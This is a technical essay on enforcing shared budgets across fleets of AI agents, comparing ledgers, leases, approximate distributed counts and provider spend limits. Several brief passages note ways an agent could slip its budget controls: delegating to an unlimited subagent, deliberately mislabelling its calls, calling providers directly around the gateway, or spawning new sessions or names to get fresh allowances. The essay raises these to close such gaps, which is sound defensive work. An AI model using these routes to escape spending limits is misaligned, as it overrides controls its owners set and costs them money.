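Telephone companies use leases to stop prepaid customers from spending more than their credit. Under RFC 8506, an internet standard for this kind of charging, a central server reserves part of the customer's credit and grants it to the network equipment as units, such as seconds or bytes. The equipment measures the use itself. When the grant runs out, it reports the units used and requests more. A grant can also carry a validity time, after which the equipment must report back even if units remain. With the last grant, the server can specify what the equipment should do when the units run out, such as end the service. An agent fleet could also mark an agent's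 last grant, so that the agent finishes its current task properly and starts no others.

Amazon's engineers described a related design for DynamoDB, the company's cloud database, at the USENIX ATC conference in 2022. Customers buy capacity for each table, and many servers, called request routers, receive the table's requests. A service called global admission control tracks the table's total use in tokens, which here are units of capacity. Each router holds tokens for a limited time, uses them on requests without consulting the service, and gets more from it when they run out or expire.

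If DynamoDB's service loses its central record, it can restart and estimate the figures again from what the routers report, because it enforces a rate and new capacity becomes available every second. A ledger for a daily total needs a record that survives restarts, because without one it would hand out the same 10,000 messages again.

### Ten thousand messages in five regions

Suppose the company replaces the fixed shares of 2,000 with leases of 500. Each region takes one lease in the morning and requests another each time it uses one up. Region A has a busy day, regions B, C and D have quiet ones, and region E sends 120 messages and then stops responding.

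| Event | Not handed out | Unspent in leases | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each region takes a lease | 7,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| A sends 500; B, C and D send 200 each; E sends 120 | 7,500 | 1,280 | 1,220 |
| A takes and uses 15 more leases | 0 | 1,280 | 8,720 |
| B, C and D return 200 each | 600 | 680 | 8,720 |
| A takes and uses the 600 | 0 | 680 | 9,320 |

Every row adds up to 10,000. After the third event the ledger has to refuse region A, although the fleet has sent only 8,720 messages. The other 1,280 are stranded budget: 300 each in regions B, C and D, and 380 in region E. The quiet regions can return most of their stranded budget because the ledger can reach them. With fixed shares, region A would have stopped at 2,000 messages, and the fleet would have sent 2,720 by the same point.

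Region E's 380 are harder to recover because the company cannot tell from silence whether the region's servers have crashed or only its connection has failed. If the ledger gives the 380 to region A while region E is still running, both regions can send 380 messages, and the total can reach 10,380 once the remaining leases are used. The ledger must therefore wait until region E can no longer send. The company can ensure this by shutting down the servers or withdrawing their access to the message service. Otherwise, it has to rely on an expiry time that it set when it granted the lease.

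O'Neil's business analogy for escrow has the same rule. A company sets money aside for a transaction abroad, then loses contact because of a revolution or a hurricane. The escrow officer returns the money only once it is clear that the other party could not have completed the deal in good faith. Meanwhile, the rest of the company's account stays available for other business.

Even after the lease expires, the ledger may not show everything region E sent. The 120 comes from the region's last report, and it may have sent more before it crashed. If it sent another 300 and the ledger reissues 380, the fleet can finish 300 over its limit. Under a cumulative limit, the ledger should therefore count the whole lease as spent, as Agent libOS does with a reservation whose outcome is unknown, unless it can read a complete record of what region E sent. That record could be a log that the region writes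 before each message, or the message service's own count. Unreported messages matter much less under a rate limit, because past use soon stops counting.

### Clocks

Expiry works only if the holder stops using the lease before the ledger reissues it, but the holder and the ledger use different clocks. If a lease ends at noon and region E's clock is three seconds slow, the region can keep sending until three seconds after noon on the ledger's clock. If the ledger reissues the lease at noon, two regions can use it during those three seconds. The ledger can prevent this by waiting three seconds before reissuing, if the company knows that no two of its clocks differ by more than that.

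Measuring a length of time instead of a time of day removes most of the problem, because the clocks then need only run at nearly the same speed. Region E starts its timer when it sends the request for a lease, and the ledger starts its own when it grants one, which is always later. If both timers ran perfectly, region E's would end first. Suppose each can run fast or slow by a fraction *ρ*. For a lease of *D* seconds, the ledger must then wait at least

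*D* × (1 + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

seconds by its own timer. With a ten-minute lease and an error of one part in 10,000, that adds about 0.12 seconds. Starting region E's timer when the reply arrives would be less safe, since a slow reply would delay the region's expiry but not the ledger's. RFC 8506 does start the validity time at the equipment when the grant arrives, but it lets the server's own timer run for twice as long.

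Allowing for clock error does not protect against a program that pauses. A server might check that its lease is valid, freeze for a minute while its host moves it to another machine, and then send the message after the lease has expired. It is safer to have the message service refuse anything sent under an expired lease, because the service handles the message at the moment it goes out. If the company cannot change the service, it needs to wait longer before reissuing the allowance, though a long enough pause can still outlast the wait.

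A lease should also expire when its period ends. If region B keeps 300 unused messages from Monday's allowance and Tuesday's full 10,000 are also available, the fleet can send 10,300 on Tuesday.

### Choosing the size of a lease

Small leases strand less unused allowance, but large ones need fewer requests to the ledger. The figures below assume that each of the five regions asks for a new lease only when its old one is empty.

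| Lease size | Requests to hand out 10,000 | Most that four other regions can hold when the ledger refuses the fifth | Most that one vanished region can take with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 20 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4 | 1 |

Leases of 2,000 messages are the same as fixed equal shares, and leases of one message are the same as asking the ledger before every message. Reducing the lease size from 2,000 to 50 recovers nearly all of the flexibility and requires only 200 requests a day. The number of holders matters as much as the lease size. If the company gave leases of 500 to 30 instances instead of five regions, the first 20 would take the entire budget and the other ten would get nothing.

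A lease must also be large enough to cover the holds that agents place against it, and the smaller shares in Khan's experiment were not. If the 30 support agents split their 100 dollars equally, each gets 3.33 dollars. If a call costs 50 cents but requires a hold of 2.50 dollars, each agent can make two calls before its remaining 2.33 dollars is too little for another hold. The fleet stops after spending 30 dollars, while a single ledger with the same holds would keep allowing calls until spending passed 97.50 dollars. Dividing a money budget among many instances therefore works badly without good cost estimates, and it is usually better to give one lease to a group of instances that share a local count.

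A ledger can shrink the leases as the budget runs down, for example by always granting a tenth of what remains. With a budget of 10,000 messages, the first lease is 1,000, and when only 1,000 remain, the next is 100. The remainder falls below 100 after about 44 grants. Shrinking the leases keeps requests infrequent while the budget is plentiful and limits how much each new lease sets aside when it is scarce. But a region that took 1,000 messages in the morning and then stopped sending still holds the unused ones, so the scheme works best if holders return what they don't need or the leases expire soon.

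O'Neil argues that shortages near the limit seldom matter. An ordinary business has a long period when every request succeeds, a very short one when the last units are in doubt, and then perhaps a long one when every request fails. O'Neil makes an exception for airline reservations, where the last seats are in doubt on nearly every flight. Whether a fleet is more like the ordinary business or the airline depends on how its owner set the limit. If a daily cap is ten times normal spending and exists to catch runaway loops, stranded budget hardly matters. If the fleet uses up its allowance every afternoon, the last few hundred messages are in doubt every day.

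When little budget remains, the holders may also spend more effort looking for it than using it. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina note that when both sites are at their limits, every attempt to obtain more fails, and they suggest that a site wait before trying again after repeated refusals. They also describe a form of starvation in which a transaction obtains a higher limit, but another transaction uses the new room before the first can run again. The site can prevent this by reserving the room for the transaction that asked for it.

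Fixed shares still have an advantage over leases from a common pool because each region can count on its share. In the example, region A took 15 leases in a row, and a region that became busy in the evening would have found nothing left. A company can combine the two methods. If it guarantees each region 1,000 messages and puts the other 5,000 in a pool, region A can send up to 6,000, and the others can still send 1,000 each no matter how late they start.

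### Budgets that agents pass to subagents

In agent software, a parent agent often leases parts of its allowance to subagents. The Python library *Concordat* does this while the program runs. When one agent passes work to another, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's, separately for tokens, tool calls and dollars. If the parent has a limit on one of these, the child must have one too. Otherwise an agent could escape its token limit by delegating to a child without one.

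Version 0.0.3 shows why the invariant requires that no term be negative. It accepted negative allowances, so a parent with 50,000 tokens could give a child −10,000 and be left with 60,000. The two amounts still added up to 50,000, and a check of the sum alone would have passed, but the parent could overspend by 10,000 tokens. Version 0.0.4 rejects negative allowances. It also stops a run whose dollar budget is exhausted, which the earlier version did not, although the application still has to record the dollars spent.

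Khan has the compiler do part of this check before the program runs. Rust can require that only one part of a program own a value at a time, and Khan applies this rule to the budget. Splitting a budget uses up the parent's budget and produces two new ones with the same total, and merging does the reverse. To test this, Khan rewrote the race between subagents as three Rust programs. One gave the same budget to two subagents, another tried to copy it, and the third kept using the parent's budget after the split. The compiler rejected all three, so a programmer learns of these mistakes before the agent has used any of its budget.

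The type prevents duplicate budgets, but the limit still depends on arithmetic while the program runs. Rust also lets a program discard a budget without returning what is left. Khan accepts this because a discarded budget can only make the agents spend less. Khan allows only code on an approved list to create new budgets. Code from outside libraries could still bypass the type by using Rust's "unsafe" features, which switch off some of the compiler's checks. Khan has not measured how much such code a typical project includes.

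The protection from ownership rules doesn't extend to a second machine. To send a budget over a network, a program must write it as a number in a message, and anyone can copy a number. Suppose a parent agent sends a subagent on another machine an allowance of 20 dollars, gets no reply, and sends the request again. If the retry reaches a third machine, two subagents each create a budget of 20 dollars from one deduction. Both programs still compile and follow the ownership rules. Restarting a program or starting a second copy has the same effect, as with any count kept inside one process.

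Khan acknowledges that the type covers only a single process and recommends a shared quota service when an application has many users and runs on several machines. Khan also sketches how the two could work together: a central service would hold the authoritative amount and grant leases, the Rust type would prevent duplication within each process, and the process would report its actual spending at the end. The supplementary code includes a prototype, but Khan leaves a full implementation and its evaluation to future work and identifies network failures during the final report as the main difficulty.

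## Approximate counts: decide locally and correct later

In a third method, each enforcement point allows actions by default, reports them afterwards, and starts refusing once the combined reports show that the fleet has reached its limit. This avoids the wait that a ledger adds to every action, and the risk that a lease leaves budget where it isn't needed. However, it doesn't guarantee that the fleet stays within its limit, which only matters when the fleet is about to reach it.

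Suppose 1,000 instances share a limit of 10,000 dollars a day, enough for 20,000 calls at 50 cents each. If an approximate count's only error is that reports arrive late, it is never higher than the true total, so it never refuses a call that an exact count would allow. A ledger allows the same 20,000 calls but makes each one wait for permission so that it can refuse any beyond the limit. If late reports let through 1,000 extra calls, the fleet overspends by 500 dollars. On a day when it spends only 6,000 dollars, there is no excess. The approximate count suits an owner who would rather lose 500 dollars now and then than delay every call.

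Agrawal, Cao and colleagues make a similar argument about people's time in *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*. Databricks, a data-processing company, gave each engineer a single monthly limit for coding agents, and between 500 and 1,000 engineers reached it every month, most of them doing normal work. The company concluded that guardrails that "slow everyone down to catch rare mistakes" do more harm than good. It now sets a small daily limit that engineers can raise by pressing a button, which an unattended program cannot do. The argument is against approvals, not exact counts, and it supports loose limits only up to a point, since Agrawal and colleagues also warn that one runaway loop can use up a month's budget in an afternoon.

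### Distributed rate limiting

An early source of the method is a network engineering paper, *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (2007). Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues wanted to cap one service's traffic across many sites without fixing each site's share in advance.

In their design, every site has a limiter, a program that forwards or discards packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Each limiter measures its own traffic over a short interval, sends the result to a few others chosen at random, and adds up the latest figures it has for all sites. In the version called global random drop, it then discards each packet with probability

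(demand − limit) / demand.

If total demand is 125 megabits per second and the limit is 100, every limiter discards 20 percent of its packets, and about 100 megabits get through. No site needs its own share of the limit because all of them apply the same percentage.

A limiter can't react to demand at another site until it receives an update, so Raghavan and colleagues conclude that no distributed limiter can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive. In their tests with two limiters and an update every 50 milliseconds, global random drop held traffic to a 10-megabit limit when averaged over a second, but traffic was uneven over shorter periods. With five limiters and an update every 500 milliseconds, it could no longer track demand accurately and discarded packets erratically. Beyond 50 limiters it no longer held the limit, and sending more messages did not help.

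A second version, flow proportional share, held a 50-megabit limit with 490 limiters. It divides the limit roughly according to how many active connections each site has. That number changes much more slowly than the traffic does, so an old count is still nearly right. An agent fleet could do the same by sharing how many instances are busy in each region instead of what they spend from second to second.

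Even approximate counting requires a fair number of messages. Raghavan and colleagues estimate that message traffic in the 490-limiter test was less than 3 percent of the limit, but they seem to have confused bytes with bits. Each limiter sent 48 bytes to three others 20 times a second, or 23 kilobits per second, which matches the figure in the paper's introduction. For 490 limiters, that comes to about 11 megabits per second, more than a fifth of the limit.

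If the limiters lose all contact with each other, they fail in the same way as separate counters, since each may allow the full amount. The paper suggests that each of the *N* limiters lower the limit it enforces by 1/*N* of the full limit for every peer it can't reach. A limiter that can't reach any peers then enforces an equal share.

### Estimating a rate from two counters

Cloudflare, which relays traffic for websites, limits how many requests one internet address can make in a given period. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats explains that a counter that resets every minute works poorly because a client limited to 50 requests per minute could send 50 at the end of one minute and 50 more at the start of the next. Storing the time of every request would prevent this but would take too much memory and processing.

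Cloudflare keeps two counters, one for the current minute and one for the previous minute, and assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spread:

estimate = previous × (60 − seconds elapsed) / 60 + current.

In Desgats's example, a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. The estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit of 50. The true number for the past 60 seconds could be anywhere from 18, if all 42 requests came in the first 15 seconds of the previous minute, to 60, if they all came in the last 45.

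Real traffic produced much smaller errors. Across 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the estimate differed from the true rate by 6 percent on average and led to a wrong decision for 0.003 percent of requests, or about 12,000. Cloudflare let through three sources that were above the limit, each by less than 15 percent, and blocked none that were below it.

These figures measure the error in the formula, but delay causes further error. Cloudflare's servers update the counters in the background so that requests don't have to wait. When a client passes the limit, the system stores a marker, and every server in the data centre checks only for that marker to decide whether to block the client. Desgats doesn't say how many requests get through before the marker appears.

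A fleet with a daily limit doesn't need the two-window formula, since its count starts at zero each day. It can still use the marker, because each instance only has to check whether the fleet has reached its limit, and a yes or no is easier to distribute than a total that keeps changing. Cloudflare also counts separately in each data centre, which works because its network normally sends all traffic from one address to the same data centre. But agents in five regions that share one budget would need a count across all five.

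### Reporting in batches

Databricks also moved its rate limiter to this method, as Soti (2025), in *High Performance Ratelimiting at Databricks*, announced. ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks*, a secondary account, gives the steps:

1. The client, the program that passes requests on to a service, allows every request unless it already has an instruction to refuse.
2. It counts how many requests it allowed and refused under each limit.
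3. About every 100 milliseconds, it reports these counts to a central server.
4. The server replies with the limits that clients have exceeded, the fraction of requests to refuse, and when to stop refusing.

The fraction is again (demand − limit) / demand. If a client's own traffic rises too sharply for the next report to come in time, the client starts refusing requests by itself. The engineers also considered letting clients fetch capacity in advance, a form of lease, but decided against it because of awkward cases at startup, on expiry and when the capacity ran out.

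Databricks later replaced the fraction with a token bucket, a balance that grows at the permitted rate and falls by one with each request. The balance can go below zero. Suppose the limit is 100 requests per second and 130 get through in one second. The balance falls to −30, so only 70 requests can get through in the next second, and the average over the two seconds is back to 100. According to ByteByteGo, the team wanted to keep overshoot within about 5 percent of the limit, which its services can tolerate, but ByteByteGo reports no measured overshoot.

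Uber went the other way and replaced token buckets with a fraction. Jiang, Gutal and Sheth (2026), in *Uber’s Rate Limiting System*, describe a limiter that handles about 80 million requests per second for more than 1,100 services. A small program on each host decides locally and reports its request counts to an aggregator for its zone. The aggregators report to controllers, which work out the overall load and send back a drop ratio:

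drop ratio = (actual rate − limit) / actual rate.

If a caller sends 150 requests per second against a limit of 100, the ratio is 50/150, so every host refuses about a third of that caller's requests. The controllers update the ratio every second, but enforcement can lag behind the traffic by 2 to 3 seconds. Jiang and colleagues say this lag rarely matters except in a very short, extremely large burst, which can end before the new ratio arrives.

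The two companies' choices are compatible because they kept their buckets in different places. Databricks keeps each limit's bucket on the server that receives the reports for that limit. Uber had a bucket on every host, so a host with a sudden burst could refuse requests while the caller's overall traffic was still below the limit.

Random refusals work better for separate web requests than for agent runs. If a run needs 20 calls and the limiter refuses each with probability one third, only about 3 runs in 10,000 would avoid a refusal, since (2/3)²⁰ ≈ 0.0003. Many of the others might fail after spending money. Refusing a third of new runs and letting the rest finish would be better, although runs already under way would keep spending for longer.

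### Why agents' counts arrive later

In TokenOps, each process by default checks its local copy of the count before a call and sends the actual cost to the shared store right after the call. Microsoft explains that a strict check would require one read of the store per call, while the default needs only a local read and a comparison. A strict check would use a more current total, but on its own it would not prevent other processes from adding to that total between the check and the update.

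The delay that matters for the limit is the *staleness*, the time from the start of an action until its cost has reached every enforcement point. A web request may finish in milliseconds, so at Uber most of the staleness comes from collecting the counts. If a model call takes 25 seconds and its cost takes another 5 to reach the other instances, the staleness is 30 seconds, most of it from the call itself. An instance can shorten this by reporting an estimated cost when the call starts and correcting it afterwards. The estimate reaches the other instances in 5 seconds instead of 30, and the call isn't delayed because the instance doesn't have to wait for a reply.

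### Rate limits recover and totals do not

Databricks and Uber limit rates, so their limiters can make up for a small excess soon afterward. If 105 requests arrive in a second that allows 100, a server is slightly too busy for a moment, and the limiter can refuse five more in the next second. But once a fleet has sent 10,500 messages under a daily limit of 10,000, refusing later messages can't bring that day's total back down. A negative balance would only record the extra 500. The company could deduct them from tomorrow's allowance, which would correct the two-day total, but the fleet would still have exceeded today's limit.

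Late reports do relatively little harm to a cumulative limit, because the delay matters only once per period. When the fleet has sent 2,000 messages by morning, a count that is 50 too low makes no difference. The error matters when the fleet reaches its limit of 10,000, and the agents all stop once the late reports arrive.

Lost counts are worse because waiting doesn't recover them and they add up from the first action of the day. If a fraction *p* of usage goes uncounted, the fleet stops only when its true total reaches *L* / (1 − *p*), where *L* is the limit. With a limit of 10,000 messages, the fleet sends about 10,101 if 1 percent of usage is lost and 11,111 if 10 percent is lost.

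A method of correcting for lost updates that works for a rate may not be accurate enough for a total. Limiters in the system of Raghavan and colleagues number their updates, so a receiver detects missing ones and scales up the newest to compensate. This assumes that the lost intervals were like the latest, which is reasonable for a rate but leaves errors in a day's total. It is safer for each instance to report its running total for the day, as the replicas of the bounded counter do, because the next report to arrive then includes everything that earlier ones failed to deliver.

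An instance that keeps its running total only in memory would still lose it on a restart, and so would a central server. ByteByteGo notes that Databricks can tolerate losing a server's counts because it needs each one for only a second. A daily count, like a ledger's record, has to survive a restart.

Databricks's counters also rely on Dicer, a system that decides which server keeps which count. *Open Sourcing Dicer* (Adya, Meek and colleagues) explains that Dicer favours availability over a strict guarantee of which server owns each key. For a short time after ownership changes, two servers might each hold part of the same count. The error soon disappears from a one-second rate, but a daily total stays wrong until the two parts are added together.

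### The largest possible overshoot

When counts are late but not lost, the fleet's overshoot is bounded. Suppose there are *N* instances, each action adds at most *c* to the total, and every enforcement point can see that addition within *d* seconds of the action's start. Each instance starts at most *r* actions per second, at least 1/*r* seconds apart, and stops starting them once the total it can see reaches the limit.

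1. Let *t* be the moment at which the true total, including actions still under way, reaches the limit. Just before *t*, it was below the limit.
2. By *t* + *d*, every enforcement point can see everything that had started by *t*. No instance starts an action after that.
3. From *t* to *t* + *d*, one instance can start at most ⌊*rd*⌋ + 1 actions, one at the beginning and another every 1/*r* seconds. The brackets mean rounding down.

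The fleet therefore overshoots by at most

*N* × (⌊*rd*⌋ + 1) × *c*.

The table gives the result for 1,000 instances that each start at most one 50-cent call every five seconds, so *r* is 0.2. The last column is *N* × *r* × *d* × *c*, the approximate overshoot if the instances make calls at that maximum rate but spread them evenly.

| Staleness | Most calls one instance can start | Largest overshoot | Overshoot with evenly spread calls |
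|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1 | $500 | $10 |
| 3 seconds | 1 | $500 | $300 |
| 5 seconds | 2 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 30 seconds | 7 | $3,500 | $3,000 |

Cutting the staleness from 30 seconds to 3 reduces the worst case from 3,500 dollars to 500. Cutting it again to a tenth of a second doesn't reduce the worst case further, because all 1,000 instances may still start a call at the same moment. Faster reports can't remove this check-then-act race. They do reduce the overshoot on an ordinary day, and how useful that is depends on how often agents act together.

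The formula does not include the size of the limit, so an overshoot of 500 dollars is 5 percent of a 10,000-dollar limit but only half a percent of a 100,000-dollar one. For the 30 support agents with a budget of 100 dollars a day, the same speeds and prices give a worst-case overshoot of 15 dollars at 3 seconds of staleness and 105 dollars at 30 seconds, which is more than the daily budget.

The formula also has to include bursts, because an agent that can start ten subagents at once can briefly exceed *r*. If a connection fails, *d* has no upper bound, so neither does the overshoot unless instances stop when their figures are too old.

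### Stopping early

A fleet with late counts can still stay strictly within its limit if it stops early enough. The *safety margin* is the largest possible overshoot, and the instances stop when the visible total reaches the limit minus this margin. With a limit of 10,000 dollars, the 1,000 instances would stop at 9,500 dollars if the staleness is 3 seconds and at 6,500 if it is 30. The support agents would stop at 85 dollars if the staleness is 3 seconds, but they could not start if it is 30, because their margin would be larger than their limit.

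The margin can leave part of the budget stranded. If few agents are active when the visible total reaches 9,500 dollars, most of the last 500 dollars goes unspent. In effect, the company has reserved 50 cents for each instance in case it starts one more call, much as if it had given each a small lease.

The company can recover this money by using a ledger for the last part of the day. When the ledger's total reaches 9,500, it signals the instances to stop deciding for themselves. The signal reaches all of them within *d* seconds, and within another *d* the ledger has recorded the cost of every call they started in the meantime. After a pause of 2*d*, or 6 seconds in this example, the ledger has an accurate total that can't exceed 10,000, and it can hand out the rest of the budget through reservations. About 19,000 of the day's 20,000 calls never have to wait for the ledger. This design is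 more complicated to build because the company needs both systems and a reliable way to switch between them.

The margin can be smaller if actions become cheaper near the limit. When a run has spent about 80 percent of its budget, TokenOps can switch it to a cheaper model and shorten its prompts. If a fleet did the same and its maximum cost per call fell from 50 cents to 10, the margin for 1,000 instances at 3 seconds would fall from 500 dollars to 100. Every instance would have to switch before the fleet reached its stopping point.

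The drop ratio can also slow the fleet down as it nears its limit. If 1,000 dollars remain for the last five hours of the day, the fleet can spend 200 dollars an hour. With a demand of 320 dollars an hour, it would refuse (320 − 200) / 320, or 37.5 percent, of new work. At 200 dollars an hour, 30 seconds of unseen spending is about 1.67 dollars. But the ratio limits average spending, and many instances could still start at the same time, so a strict limit would need the full margin. The fleet may also refuse work in the afternoon to save money for an evening that turns out to be quiet.

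### Refunding the excess

Some sellers let customers overshoot, and the sellers bear the cost. OpenAI sells credits that customers can use after they reach the normal usage limits of its coding agent Codex and its video generator Sora. According to Cohen (2026), in *Beyond rate limits*, the system first uses whatever remains of the normal limit. If that is not enough, it checks that the customer has enough credits and gives a single answer on whether to allow the request before the request proceeds. It deducts the credits afterwards.

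The later steps keep separate records of what the customer did, what OpenAI charges for it, and each change to the balance. Every event carries an idempotency key. The system changes the balance and writes the matching record in one database transaction, and processes each account's changes one at a time. If the delay lets a customer spend more credits than they have, OpenAI automatically refunds the difference. Cohen calls this choosing "provable correctness and user trust over strict enforcement".

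The post's claim that concurrent requests can never race to spend the same credits is true of the deductions, but not of the earlier check. If a customer has 10 credits and three 8-credit requests arrive together, all three may pass the check before the first deduction. The deductions would then total 24 credits, and OpenAI would have to refund 14. Its refund rule would be unnecessary if the check were always up to date. Cohen doesn't report how often refunds happen or how large they are.

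Online advertising has similar rules for larger amounts. Google's *About spending limits* gives the example of an advertiser with an average daily budget of 10 dollars. For most campaigns, Google may charge up to twice that budget in a day (20 dollars) and up to 30.4 times it in a month (304 dollars). Its systems should stop showing the ads at these limits but may do so late. If people click on 23 dollars' worth of ads in a day, the advertiser pays 20 and Google covers the other 3. If a month's clicks come to 310 dollars, Google covers 6.

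Only the last 3 of those 23 dollars count as an error. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* treats spending between 10 and 20 dollars as normal, and quieter days are supposed to balance it. Google also decides where refunds begin. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Can Now Spend Twice Your Daily Budget* (2017) quotes the announcement that campaigns could spend up to twice their daily budget from 4 October 2017. A refund that starts at 20 dollars doesn't protect an advertiser who needs to stay within 10 dollars every day.

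Refunds work here because OpenAI and Google are cancelling their own charges. A company that runs agents is usually the buyer. If its support fleet spends 115 dollars against its own limit of 100, the model provider has delivered everything it billed for and owes nothing back. The company can restore the affected team's credits, but it still pays the extra 15 dollars. It would have a claim only if the provider had promised to enforce the limit.

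For its own model service, Databricks checks each request before admitting it instead of correcting later, and refuses the request if the longest permitted answer would exceed the customer's limit on output tokens. ByteByteGo likewise concludes that a system needs a different design if each excess request costs real money or breaks a contract. The size of the excess can be irrelevant in such cases, because reading even one extra customer record breaches a contract that allows a company to read 5,000.

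A company can delay sending messages, since it can't undo that step. The agent puts each message in a queue and continues its work, and the message leaves only after *d* seconds. By then the queue has counted every earlier message, so it can discard any beyond the 10,000th. This requires an agreed order for messages from different regions, and the agent must not tell a customer that an email has gone out while it is still in the queue. The same delay can't protect a limit on records read, because the agent needs each record before it can continue.

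## Which actions are counted together, and where

Ledgers, leases and approximate counts all include only the actions that reach them, and they group those actions by label. If a support agent's call goes through a second account that isn't counted, or is labelled as another team's work, the support fleet's total will be wrong with any of these methods. The choice of method matters only once an organisation has decided where to count actions and which agents share a limit.

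### Gateways, runs and accounts

A *gateway* is a server that passes requests from an organisation's programs to its model providers. Cloudflare (2026), which sells one, describes dollar budgets that count spending across all requests. An administrator can set them by model, provider, or a label such as user, team or application. When spending reaches the limit, the gateway blocks further requests or sends them to a fallback model. The main advantage of counting at the gateway is that the agents' code doesn't have to report anything, so a programmer who forgets about the budget can't bypass it as long as every request goes through the gateway. An agent that holds the provider's key can send requests directly to the provider, so the organisation should keep that key only on the gateway.

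Microsoft objects that gateways count by key, although costs come from runs. One run may start subagents, retry failed steps and hand work to another service, so its calls can go out under several keys, to several providers and from several processes. The gateway receives them as unrelated requests. TokenOps gives each run an identifier and passes it along with the work, so that every call in the run counts against the same budget.

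This objection is more about the label than the location. A gateway could also count by run if every request carried the run's identifier and the gateway accepted it as a budget label. Microsoft's comparison table lists LiteLLM gateway budgets as applying to a project or user, but the post's reference list describes LiteLLM's documentation as covering budgets for agent sessions. Microsoft also argues that a budget cap acts on a total known only after the fact. That is true of a cap based on the monthly bill, but Cloudflare's gateway adds the cost of each request to a running total.

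Counting by run also has gaps. TokenOps relies on a wrapper, which is code around each model call, so it misses any call a programmer makes without one. A cap on each run also doesn't limit the fleet's total, though Microsoft also lists budgets by agent type, which come closer to a fleet limit.

A model gateway does not receive the emails and database queries that an agent's tools send directly. The best place to count these is usually the last system that all of them must pass through, such as the mail server for emails or the database for queries.

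Payments are counted together at the account the money leaves. Fireblocks, a company that holds digital currency for businesses, lets an agent pay without holding the account's private keys. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks checks it against a cap per payment and a cap per hour or day. These caps hold even if an attacker takes over the agent's machine. The account's balance also limits how much the agent can spend.

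Fireblocks suggests a separate account for each agent or one for each team's fleet, and only the shared account puts a team's agents under one total. A balance works as a daily limit only if each morning's refill tops it up to 100 dollars. If the refill adds 100 dollars regardless of what is left, unspent money carries over, as it does with a lease that outlasts its day.

An account-level cap counts all charges to that account and no others. The Fireblocks balance doesn't include the bill for model calls, and a limit at one model provider doesn't count spending at another.

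### Spend limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI customers can set a monthly spending limit for their whole organisation or for one project. *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a notification while traffic continues, from hard limits, which customers have to switch on and which make requests fail. It warns that enforcement is "not instantaneous" and that a small amount of extra usage can get through while the change spreads. *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* repeats the warning, but neither page says how long the delay lasts or how large the excess can be. A customer therefore can't calculate the safety margin that a strict limit would need.

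OpenAI now documents a hard spending limit as well as alerts, so older advice about these settings can mislead. In an OpenAI forum discussion, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user concluded that nobody should rely on the budget settings as hard caps, which is still right for alerts.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a monthly spending cap that depends on the customer's usage tier. The cap is $500 for Start, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale. Customers can set a lower limit for the whole organisation and separate limits for its *workspaces*, which an organisation can use to divide up its usage. The organisation's limit applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. Anthropic doesn't say whether there is a delay in enforcement.

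Anthropic says that a spend limit on the default workspace may not count or stop some usage there, including sessions of Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. The organisation's limit does cover that usage. A company that ran its fleet in the default workspace and capped only that workspace could therefore fail to limit its agents' spending.

Both companies' limits are monthly. Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* confirms this for organisations and workspaces in the Claude Console, where developers manage their accounts. A company that wants to spend at most 100 dollars a day can set a monthly limit of 3,000 dollars, but a runaway fleet could spend it all on the first day and leave every agent without a model for the rest of the month. A provider's cap is therefore most useful as a backstop to the company's own daily count.

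The agents also need to recognise the refusal. OpenAI's hard limits and Anthropic's tier caps both return error 429, which is also the code for a temporary rate limit. An agent that treats every 429 as a brief delay will keep retrying a request that cannot succeed until somebody raises the limit or the month ends. Both providers include a more specific code that distinguishes the two cases. When a customer reaches a limit it set itself, Anthropic generally returns error 400 instead.

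### Labels and identities

Even when an organisation counts actions in the right place, it can charge them to the wrong budget. With Cloudflare's ordinary spend limits, the application labels each request with a user, team or other category, and Cloudflare says its gateway "trusts whatever it receives." If a support agent sends the label "research" by mistake, the research team pays for the call and the support fleet's total is too low. An agent that can choose its own label could mislabel its calls deliberately.

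Verified identity removes this weakness. Cloudflare is testing a version in which the caller logs in through the company's identity system and the gateway takes the name from the login. Each agent can have its own named credential, so an administrator can see how much a code-review agent spent and limit that agent without affecting the others. But if thirty instances share a credential, the gateway can add up their spending but can't tell which instance is in a loop.

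A shared credential hides individual usage from the provider too. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* covers a gateway that companies run themselves for their developers. By default, the gateway forwards everything under one credential, so the provider's bill shows a single customer. The gateway has to track each developer's spending itself because nobody can work out each developer's share from the bill.

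Labels can also be out of date. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents shared resource budgets* explains how customers of its data platform can give each team a budget for using an agent. An administrator tags each user with a team, and the platform charges the user's spending to that team's budget. A tag change can take up to eight hours to take effect in the budgets, so someone who moves from finance to marketing in the morning may still be spending finance's credits in the afternoon.

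### How a new name becomes a new budget

A limit attached to a key, a session or an agent's name is easy to bypass because the count usually starts at zero for a new one. This can happen unintentionally. Under the session rule in Docker's *Budget*, a scheduler that opens a new session for each support ticket gives every ticket a new budget.

Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* (2026) describes a partial fix for this gap. In Redpanda's gateway and control system for agents, an administrator can replace the default budget with a special one for a particular agent. Adding that budget mid-month, or deleting and recreating it, doesn't erase what the agent has already spent. A new agent with the same name as a deleted one continues the old agent's count. However, if an organisation has no default budget, a new special budget starts at zero.

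An agent with a *different* name still gets a fresh allowance, because by default every agent has its own. Calls that a user makes directly, without an agent, don't count towards these budgets. A fleet limit is therefore safest when the organisation attaches it to something the agents cannot create more of, such as the company's account. If agents can create keys, sessions or other agents, limits on those are useful only if a limit on the whole fleet also applies.

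### One shared pot or many separate ones

A budget for several agents can be shared among them or applied to each one separately. In Docker, agents that refer to the same named budget share it within a run, so they can't multiply it by starting subagents.

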